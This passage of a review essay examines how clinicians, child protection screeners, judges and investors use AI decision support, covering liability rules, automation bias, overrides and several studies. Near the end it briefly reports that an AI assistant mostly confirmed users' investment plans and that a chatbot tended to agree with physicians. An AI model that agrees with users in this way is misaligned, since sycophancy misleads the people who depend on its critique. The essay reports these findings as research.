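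The old preference for lists had little to do with supporting the earlier steps of a decision, because a ranked list of treatments still proposes a final decision, with more choices. Software that suggests tests can still fall under device rules. The FDA accepts a list of next steps as a form of output, but SepsisLab predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within four hours, and that urgency would probably make it a device.

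A developer could satisfy the independent-review condition with explanations that hardly anyone reads, because the condition concerns whether the software allows clinicians to review the reasons for a recommendation. In CAMO-Net's antibiotic study, clinicians rarely opened the explanations. If a patient came to harm after a clinician left an explanation unread, the clinician's position could be worse because the reasons were one click away.

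### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on the person using the software. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

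Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions, so the duty still applies to a tool that presents evidence without a conclusion. The article ensures that a clinician can disagree with the AI, but it doesn't protect her if she overrides it and turns out to be wrong. Other laws determine the consequences.

The Act treats much medical software as high-risk, but these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

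### Information without a recommendation

A British project called Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) argues that the form of an AI system's output should depend on who carries the legal risk. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes mock consultations between National Health Service clinicians and actors. The clinicians had to decide whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin or advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean section.

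The researchers compared six arrangements, one of which had no AI. In the other five, the AI gave a recommendation, relevant information such as risk figures, or both, or it talked to the patient beforehand in one of two ways. Each clinician tried three of the six, chosen at random. The AI was simulated, as in the trauma experiment.

Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked having risk figures to show the patient. Recommendations seemed too black and white, and left out things such as one woman's trauma from an earlier birth. Some clinicians also wanted to find out where a recommendation came from, which could take up the time the tool was supposed to save.

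Lawton and colleagues argue that a recommendation puts the clinician at a legal disadvantage whether she follows it or rejects it. If the patient comes to harm after she rejects it, she has to justify that decision. If she followed it, she is probably still liable, because British product liability law dates from 1987 and is hard to apply to AI. The company that made the software may pay nothing. They call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", because she absorbs blame that others should share.

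They therefore recommend that hospitals use AI only to provide information until the law changes. They want clinicians to share liability with the people who design, produce and deploy the software, not to be exempt from it. This would give companies a stronger reason to prevent errors that no individual clinician can fix. The European Union has already reformed its product liability rules, but the reforms don't apply in Britain.

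The case for sharing liability is stronger than the case for withholding recommendations until liability is shared. The consultations record what clinicians prefer and fear, but their preference for information does not show that patients do better with information alone. In the trauma experiment, information gave a clear benefit only when it came with recommendations. If a recommendation prevents harm, removing it to protect the clinician leaves more patients injured and may expose her to more claims.

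### Blame for an ignored fact

Information can also create liability. One obstetrician in the British study referred to a note about a vertical scar from a birth at 26 weeks, a well-established reason to avoid a vaginal birth. She expected a panel of experts to say that the AI's output had thrown her off and that she had made the wrong decision. "So yeah, it would be my fault," she said. Her worry came from a fact that was available to her, whatever the AI had advised.

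The same could happen with the breathless man. Suppose the software never mentions a clot but highlights the letter about his knee surgery and suggests a D-dimer. The physician is busy and neither reads further nor orders the test, and the man collapses. His lawyer could have found the letter in his record without the software, but because the software highlighted it, the physician can no longer argue that no reasonable physician would have found it among hundreds of pages in the time she had.

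Bernstein's experiments provide some evidence that jurors would react this way. The AI flagged bleeding on a brain scan, which is much closer to highlighting a finding than to recommending a treatment. Participants still blamed the radiologist more for missing bleeding that the AI had flagged. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologist's whole task was to decide whether there was bleeding, whereas the knee surgery is one of several clues for the physician treating the breathless man.

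Showing evidence for several diagnoses has a similar drawback. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe a study in progress that compares a single recommendation with two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification, to see whether clinicians feel more responsible for their decisions when they have to choose between the two. Feeling responsible may improve their judgment, but whichever diagnosis a clinician chooses, the software will have stored an argument for the other one.

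Process-oriented support does have one legal advantage. It can help the physician leave a better record of her own reasoning. A note that she considered a clot, examined the man's legs and found no swelling would help show that she took reasonable care, even if she was wrong. But such notes take time to write, and clinicians already complain about documentation.

No experiment described here has tested how jurors judge a physician who ignores a highlighted fact or a suggested test. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the same case of an injured patient and changing only whether the software had highlighted a fact, suggested a test or recommended a treatment. Suggested tests deserve particular attention because a blood test seems harmless, so refusing one may be harder to defend than refusing a drug. A physician who wants a record that is easy to defend may order every test the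 software suggests, which would expose her patients to extra blood draws, false alarms and delays.

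## How far the findings hold in child protection, courts and investing

Child protection workers and judges also receive AI advice that they are free to reject, though they may have to defend doing so later. Research on their decisions, and on how people invest, can help show which clinical findings depend on something particular to medicine. Five conditions seem especially likely to affect whether a finding applies outside medicine.

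### Five conditions for transfer

Time pressure limits how much help people can use before they decide. Many of the trauma clinicians had answered before the recommendation appeared, while the pilots in the diversion experiment could prepare during the quiet part of a flight.

If no one ever learns the right answer, experts can't adjust their trust in the AI, and researchers can't count overreliance or underreliance.

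A person who has information the model lacks can outperform it, as the breathless man's physician can when she sees his swollen calf. Responsibility affects whether she dares to act on what she sees. If she can gather more data, she can settle a disagreement with the AI by ordering a test, but software that suggests tests is useless to someone who can't order any.

| Condition | Sepsis treatment | Child protection hotline | Pretrial hearing | Investment experiment |
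|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | High | Varies with the calls | Usually a short hearing | None |
| Is the right answer ever known? | Often for the diagnosis, rarely for the dose | Rarely, and people dispute what counts as right | Only for defendants the judge releases | Returns are known, but not whether the choice was wise |
| Information the model lacks | The patient's appearance and wishes | Details of the allegation, the caller's motives | What the judge hears in court | The market news that participants read |
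| Who is responsible? | The clinician | A supervisor, whose overrides the county monitors | The judge | Nobody, since the client was fictional |
| Can the expert gather more data? | Yes, with tests and examinations | Yes, by calling people or opening an investigation | Very little during the hearing | Yes, by reading about each fund |

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a reason to expect different mistakes in different fields. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as identifying a fault in a cockpit, where there is a truth to discover. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where both humans and machines are bound to be wrong sometimes. By this reasoning, clinicians should be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, and call workers and judges more likely to dismiss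 a sound warning. But the clinical officers in Nairobi often failed to act on sound warnings about diagnosis and treatment, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

### How a score enters a call worker's decision

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, anyone worried about a child's safety can call a hotline. A call screener asks what happened, looks up the family in public records and recommends whether the county should investigate. Staff call investigating a report "screening in" and closing it without an investigation "screening out". A supervisor makes the final decision.

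Since August 2016, screeners have also used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It draws on hundreds of items in the county's records, including earlier contact with child protection, criminal justice and mental health services. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later paper with the same main title, describe the original version. One model estimated the chance that the county would place a child outside the home, and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The software turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker a single number:

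shown score = the highest score from either model for any child in the report

If a child scores 15 for a new report and 17 for removal from home, the worker sees 17. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the software flags the report for investigation, and the screener can't close it without the supervisor's approval.

The screener runs the tool after talking to the caller and searching the records, so she usually has her own view before she sees the number. The county therefore already uses the order that looked promising in the trauma and pilot experiments, although nothing in the software helps her form that view.

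### Complaints after five years of use

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors for about 37 hours in total. These workers had used their tool for years, whereas most of the clinicians in the interview studies had judged mock-ups or prototypes.

The workers complained that the score left out the circumstances of the case. One report's score seemed to be high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode it. Another report had a low score, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative the software had no data on, so they screened the report in. They were also wary of what they called retaliation reports, in which separated parents keep reporting each other. Each report can raise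 the score, and only someone who has spoken to the callers is likely to suspect the motive.

The tool's designers deliberately kept workers from knowing much about how it reached its scores, because they worried that workers who understood it would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Workers still made a game of guessing scores, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Much of what they learned was right, but they mistakenly believed that a report with more people in it always scored higher, when additional children lowered the score. One supervisor had watched a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason.

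The county's analytics team holds monthly meetings about how often staff override the flag, and some workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. They also had to justify each override in writing, which they found tedious. Some admitted to following the score against their own judgment. These interviews provide some evidence for Modi's concern about making clinicians justify only their disagreements.

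*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues more generally that such pressures, along with short deadlines and scarce resources, determine how child welfare staff make decisions. Most experiments on human-AI decisions take place in laboratories or on crowdsourcing sites, where none of these pressures exist.

Workers didn't always describe their own behaviour accurately. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. During the observation, the same person switched from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was below the level that triggers the flag, so the rules didn't require that recommendation.

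### Two different questions

The workers also objected to what the tool predicts. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the score estimated the risk that the county would remove the child from home within two years. One screener pointed out that an investigation itself raises that risk, because only the county can remove a child. The original Epic sepsis model had a similar flaw, because it used antibiotics as a predictor.

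The mismatch makes it hard to apply the standard of complementarity. In the example of 100 patients, the clinician and the AI answered the same question, so we could count how often each was right. If a screener closes a report because the child is safe tonight, and the county removes the child 18 months later, the screener's decision and a high score from the AI could both have been right. Kawakami and colleagues warn that comparing workers with the AI on how well they predict removals would judge the workers on a task they weren't doing.

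All four supervisors and some of the screeners consulted the score when they were unsure, and one screener thought it might correct a personal bias, for example about a dirty house. But scores in the middle of the range, roughly 10 to 14, frustrated staff because they came with no reasons, and staff mostly disregarded them. Staff wanted to know the main factors behind a score and how it would change if they removed an irrelevant one. They also wanted help justifying a decision to the caseworkers who would carry out the investigation.

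Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, showed 12 screeners and supervisors from the same office ten ideas for a redesign. The workers liked ideas that offered understanding, control and a way to give feedback, but were uncomfortable with comparisons to similar past cases. Intensive care clinicians had asked for such comparisons when guidelines did not cover a case. The groups may differ because two patients with similar blood results often respond similarly to a drug, whereas two families with similar records may have little in common. If so, designers can't assume that a display that works in a hospital will work in a child protection office.

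### When a glitch made the scores wrong

A software fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to see how workers treat wrong scores in real cases. For some time after the tool launched, some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's actual history. The county later recalculated the scores, so the researchers could compare the score each worker saw with the one the software should have shown. Most of the errors were small.

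Workers followed the tool less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the 2022 analysis, Fogliato and colleagues report that workers appropriately overrode most wrong recommendations and avoided overlooking children whose risk the tool had underestimated. But workers showed a slight automation bias when the tool wrongly flagged a report for investigation.

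This is some of the best evidence that experts can catch an AI's mistakes at work, because the families were real and the workers did not know they were taking part in a study. But the workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. Suppose a worker never looks at the score, and investigates 70% of the reports that deserve a high one and 40% of those that deserve a low one. She will appear to follow 70% of the correct high scores but only 40% of the mistaken ones, so she will avoid many of the tool's errors without having looked at its scores.

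The Allegheny workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it arrived, so they didn't ignore it entirely. But overriding more of the wrong scores is weaker evidence of good judgment about the AI than it seems. The fault was also fairly easy to compensate for, because the software had lost facts that the workers could still look up in the records. They would have less to go on if a model weighed correct facts badly.

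"Wrong" in these studies means different from the recalculated score, not wrong about the child. If the county closes a report, it may never learn what happened at home, so the researchers can't say how many children the overrides protected.

Fogliato and colleagues found that workers' discretion made racial and socioeconomic disparities in screening substantially smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by some of Kawakami's co-authors, reaches the same conclusion about race. It quotes a worker who considered a prison sentence from ten years ago irrelevant to the present. But disparities were about the same before and after the county adopted the tool, so workers seem to have kept the algorithm from widening the existing gap but not to have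 closed it.

### Judges and pretrial risk

In many US courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a statistical estimate of the risk that the defendant will commit another offence or miss a court date. Simulations had suggested that such estimates could let judges jail far fewer people. In the studies of real courts that Fogliato and colleagues review, reductions that large were rare, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the recommendations.

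This variation sometimes made courts less equal. A 2019 study by Albright, which the review describes, found that the racial gap in detention grew after courts began using the tools. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Discretion had a worse effect here than in Allegheny, but the two results rest on different comparisons. Albright compared courts before and after they began using a tool, while the favourable Allegheny result compares workers with an algorithm that never decided alone.

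Judges also respond unevenly to mistakes. Bushway and colleagues studied Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, judges tended to become more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount it when it was mistakenly high. Clinicians in the antibiotic study showed a similar imbalance, accepting advice to keep a patient on a drip more readily than advice to switch to tablets. Clinicians leaned towards what felt safer and judges towards leniency, so the direction in which an AI's errors do most harm may depend on the profession.

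### What a randomised court study can measure

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because laws, crime rates and judges also change. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which cases come with a recommendation. Kosuke Imai and colleagues used a randomised study of pretrial risk recommendations to compare decisions by the judge alone, the judge with AI and the AI alone.

The obvious obstacle is that nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. Randomisation gets round part of it. Among 100 defendants, let *d* be the number the judge detains, *f* the number who fail after release (by offending or missing court), and *q* the number who would fail if the judge released everyone. Then *q* − *f* of the detained defendants would have failed, and the judge detained the others unnecessarily:

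unnecessary detentions = *d* − (*q* − *f*)

Nobody knows *q*, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the recommendation, so it drops out of the comparison:

change in unnecessary detentions = change in *d* + change in *f*

Suppose judges detain 30 of 100 defendants without the recommendation and 25 with it, while failures after release rise from 10 to 12. The recommendation has prevented three unnecessary detentions and led to two more failures. People will disagree about whether that is an improvement, but researchers can count both effects.

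They can't do the same for the AI alone, because it never released anyone. Suppose it would have released 80 of the defendants whom the judge handled without it. The judge released 65 of these, and 8 failed. The judge detained the other 15, and we don't know how many of them would have failed, so the AI's total could be anywhere from 8 to 23 failures, compared with the judge's 10. The AI might have released more people with fewer failures than the judge, or with more than twice as many.

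A test on X-rays has no such gap, because a panel can read every image regardless of what the radiologist decided. Showing that the AI would do better alone is therefore much harder in a court than in a radiology department, and the case for leaving decisions to the AI depends on showing this.

### Investment advice from two assistants

Outside medicine and aviation, researchers have most directly compared giving users a recommendation with helping them reason for themselves in the field of investing. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, asked 21 people to invest for a fictional client, a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. They could choose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which hold a mix of shares and trade on a stock exchange.

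Participants built a portfolio without AI, then revised it twice, once with each of two assistants in random order. Both used the language model GPT-4o. RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell when participants pressed a button. With ExtendAI, participants wrote down their plan and reasons, and the assistant returned the text with its comments inserted. The researchers had instructed it to point out gaps and risks but not to recommend particular funds. Participants could ask each assistant only once.

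| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Average fall in unevenness across countries | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Average fall in unevenness across industries | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Average number of trades | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 18 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
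| Said it gave them new insights | 14 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Preferred it | 11 of 21 | 10 of 21 |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes, but the portfolio figures hardly support a ranking. The researchers ran no significance tests because the study was exploratory. The number of countries varied widely from person to person. If each person's two results were unrelated, the difference of 0.7 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −2.7 to 4.0. RecommendAI did slightly better on the spread across industries. An even spread is only a rough sign of a good portfolio, since few advisers would put as much money into a tiny market as into a large one.

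Participants took twice as long with ExtendAI and spent about half of that time writing the plan. Some said the writing made them think, so part of any benefit may have come from writing rather than from the AI's comments. A third version with a written plan but no feedback would have shown how much the comments added.

The drop from 18 confident participants to 9 satisfied ones is more striking. The researchers suggest people had relied too much on RecommendAI, or felt less ownership of its choices and blamed it when they lost money. But the researchers had invented the market prices, so a disappointing result didn't mean the decision was bad.

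### Fresh ideas or a second look at one's own

Preferences were split almost evenly because people wanted different things. Those who preferred RecommendAI liked being able to act on its advice at once, and said it suggested funds they would not have thought of. One compared it to a friend who knows about finance. Those who preferred ExtendAI felt more in control and found its comments easier to check, because they already understood the plan. Other participants found ExtendAI's comments too general, and one complained that they gave no idea of what to do instead. Clinicians had made a similar complaint about risk scores that came without a next step.

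ExtendAI also had trouble changing participants' minds. Several said that it mostly confirmed what they had written, and one admitted to looking for sentences that did so. Another worried about becoming overconfident as a result. The chatbot in Everett and colleagues' trial similarly tended to agree with physicians when it had seen their answers. A tool that comments on the user's plan has to see the plan, so designers would have to address this risk by making the tool more critical, which some of the investors asked for.

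Zhang and Reicherts describe an older chatbot that avoided giving opinions. It asked experienced stock investors preset questions about a planned purchase, which led them to consider points they had neglected, but some of the questions were irrelevant to what the investor was thinking about. A language model could tailor its questions to the plan, but the more it tailors them, the more they may follow the user's own assumptions.

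They also say the fund experiment confirms that their findings apply to generative AI, at least for decisions. An experiment with 21 people who had no money at stake is too limited to confirm that. Eighteen had experience with such funds, but the researchers recruited most participants through personal networks and mailing lists, and none was making a professional decision for a real client. Participants could also accept some suggestions and reject others, whereas Reicherts and colleagues expect a recommendation to cause more trouble when there is a single answer to accept or reject, as in a diagnosis.

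### Clinical concerns that reappear, and some that don't

Child protection workers also felt pressure to agree with the AI, though they faced no threat of a lawsuit. The monthly meetings and written justifications were enough to create that pressure. Reforming medical liability might therefore do less than its supporters hope if hospitals keep tracking how often each clinician overrides the software. A hospital could reduce the pressure by reviewing a sample of cases in which clinicians agreed with the software, as well as cases in which they disagreed.

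The workers interviewed in Allegheny rarely described alert fatigue, although they often thought the scores were too high. The screener runs the tool once, at a fixed point in her work, and it doesn't interrupt her. This suggests that the fatigue comes more from how hospitals deliver warnings than from AI advice itself. The workers also didn't complain that the score came too late, probably because they saw it while they were still deciding.

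Whether people lose skill by relying on these tools is an open question in all three fields. Allegheny workers said they disagreed with the tool less and discussed its faults less often than they used to, but they attributed this to habit and to the county's dismissive replies. To find out whether the workers' judgment had weakened, researchers would have to test them without the score, as doctors in Poland were tested on colonoscopies without AI.

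None of the child protection or court studies described here compares a score with help for the earlier steps. A hotline would be a good place to test such help. Software could show the screener that the father in the record is in jail, or prompt the screener to ask the caller who lives in the house, and the screener could act on this during the call. A judge at a short hearing would have fewer ways to use such a prompt.

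The evidence from different fields is also not fully independent, because some of the studies share researchers. Sivaraman led the sepsis experiments and worked on both sets of Allegheny interviews, and Zhang worked on the pilot and the investment experiments. Researchers who have found a problem in one field are well placed to recognise it in another, but they may also be too quick to see it. The agreement would be more convincing if other teams had found the same things.

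The SepsisLab paper suggests that its approach could extend to military and emergency decisions. This is a conjecture, since the study tested the software only on sepsis. The trauma experiment involved emergencies, but its display did not suggest what to find out next. SepsisLab also needs records of thousands of past patients with known outcomes and a short list of tests that staff can order. Some emergency departments could meet those requirements, but a military commander often could not, and would also face an opponent who hides information or plants false reports. Software that estimates a missing fact from past cases would then give its most certain estimates when the opponent has behaved as usual, which is when a deception is most likely to work.
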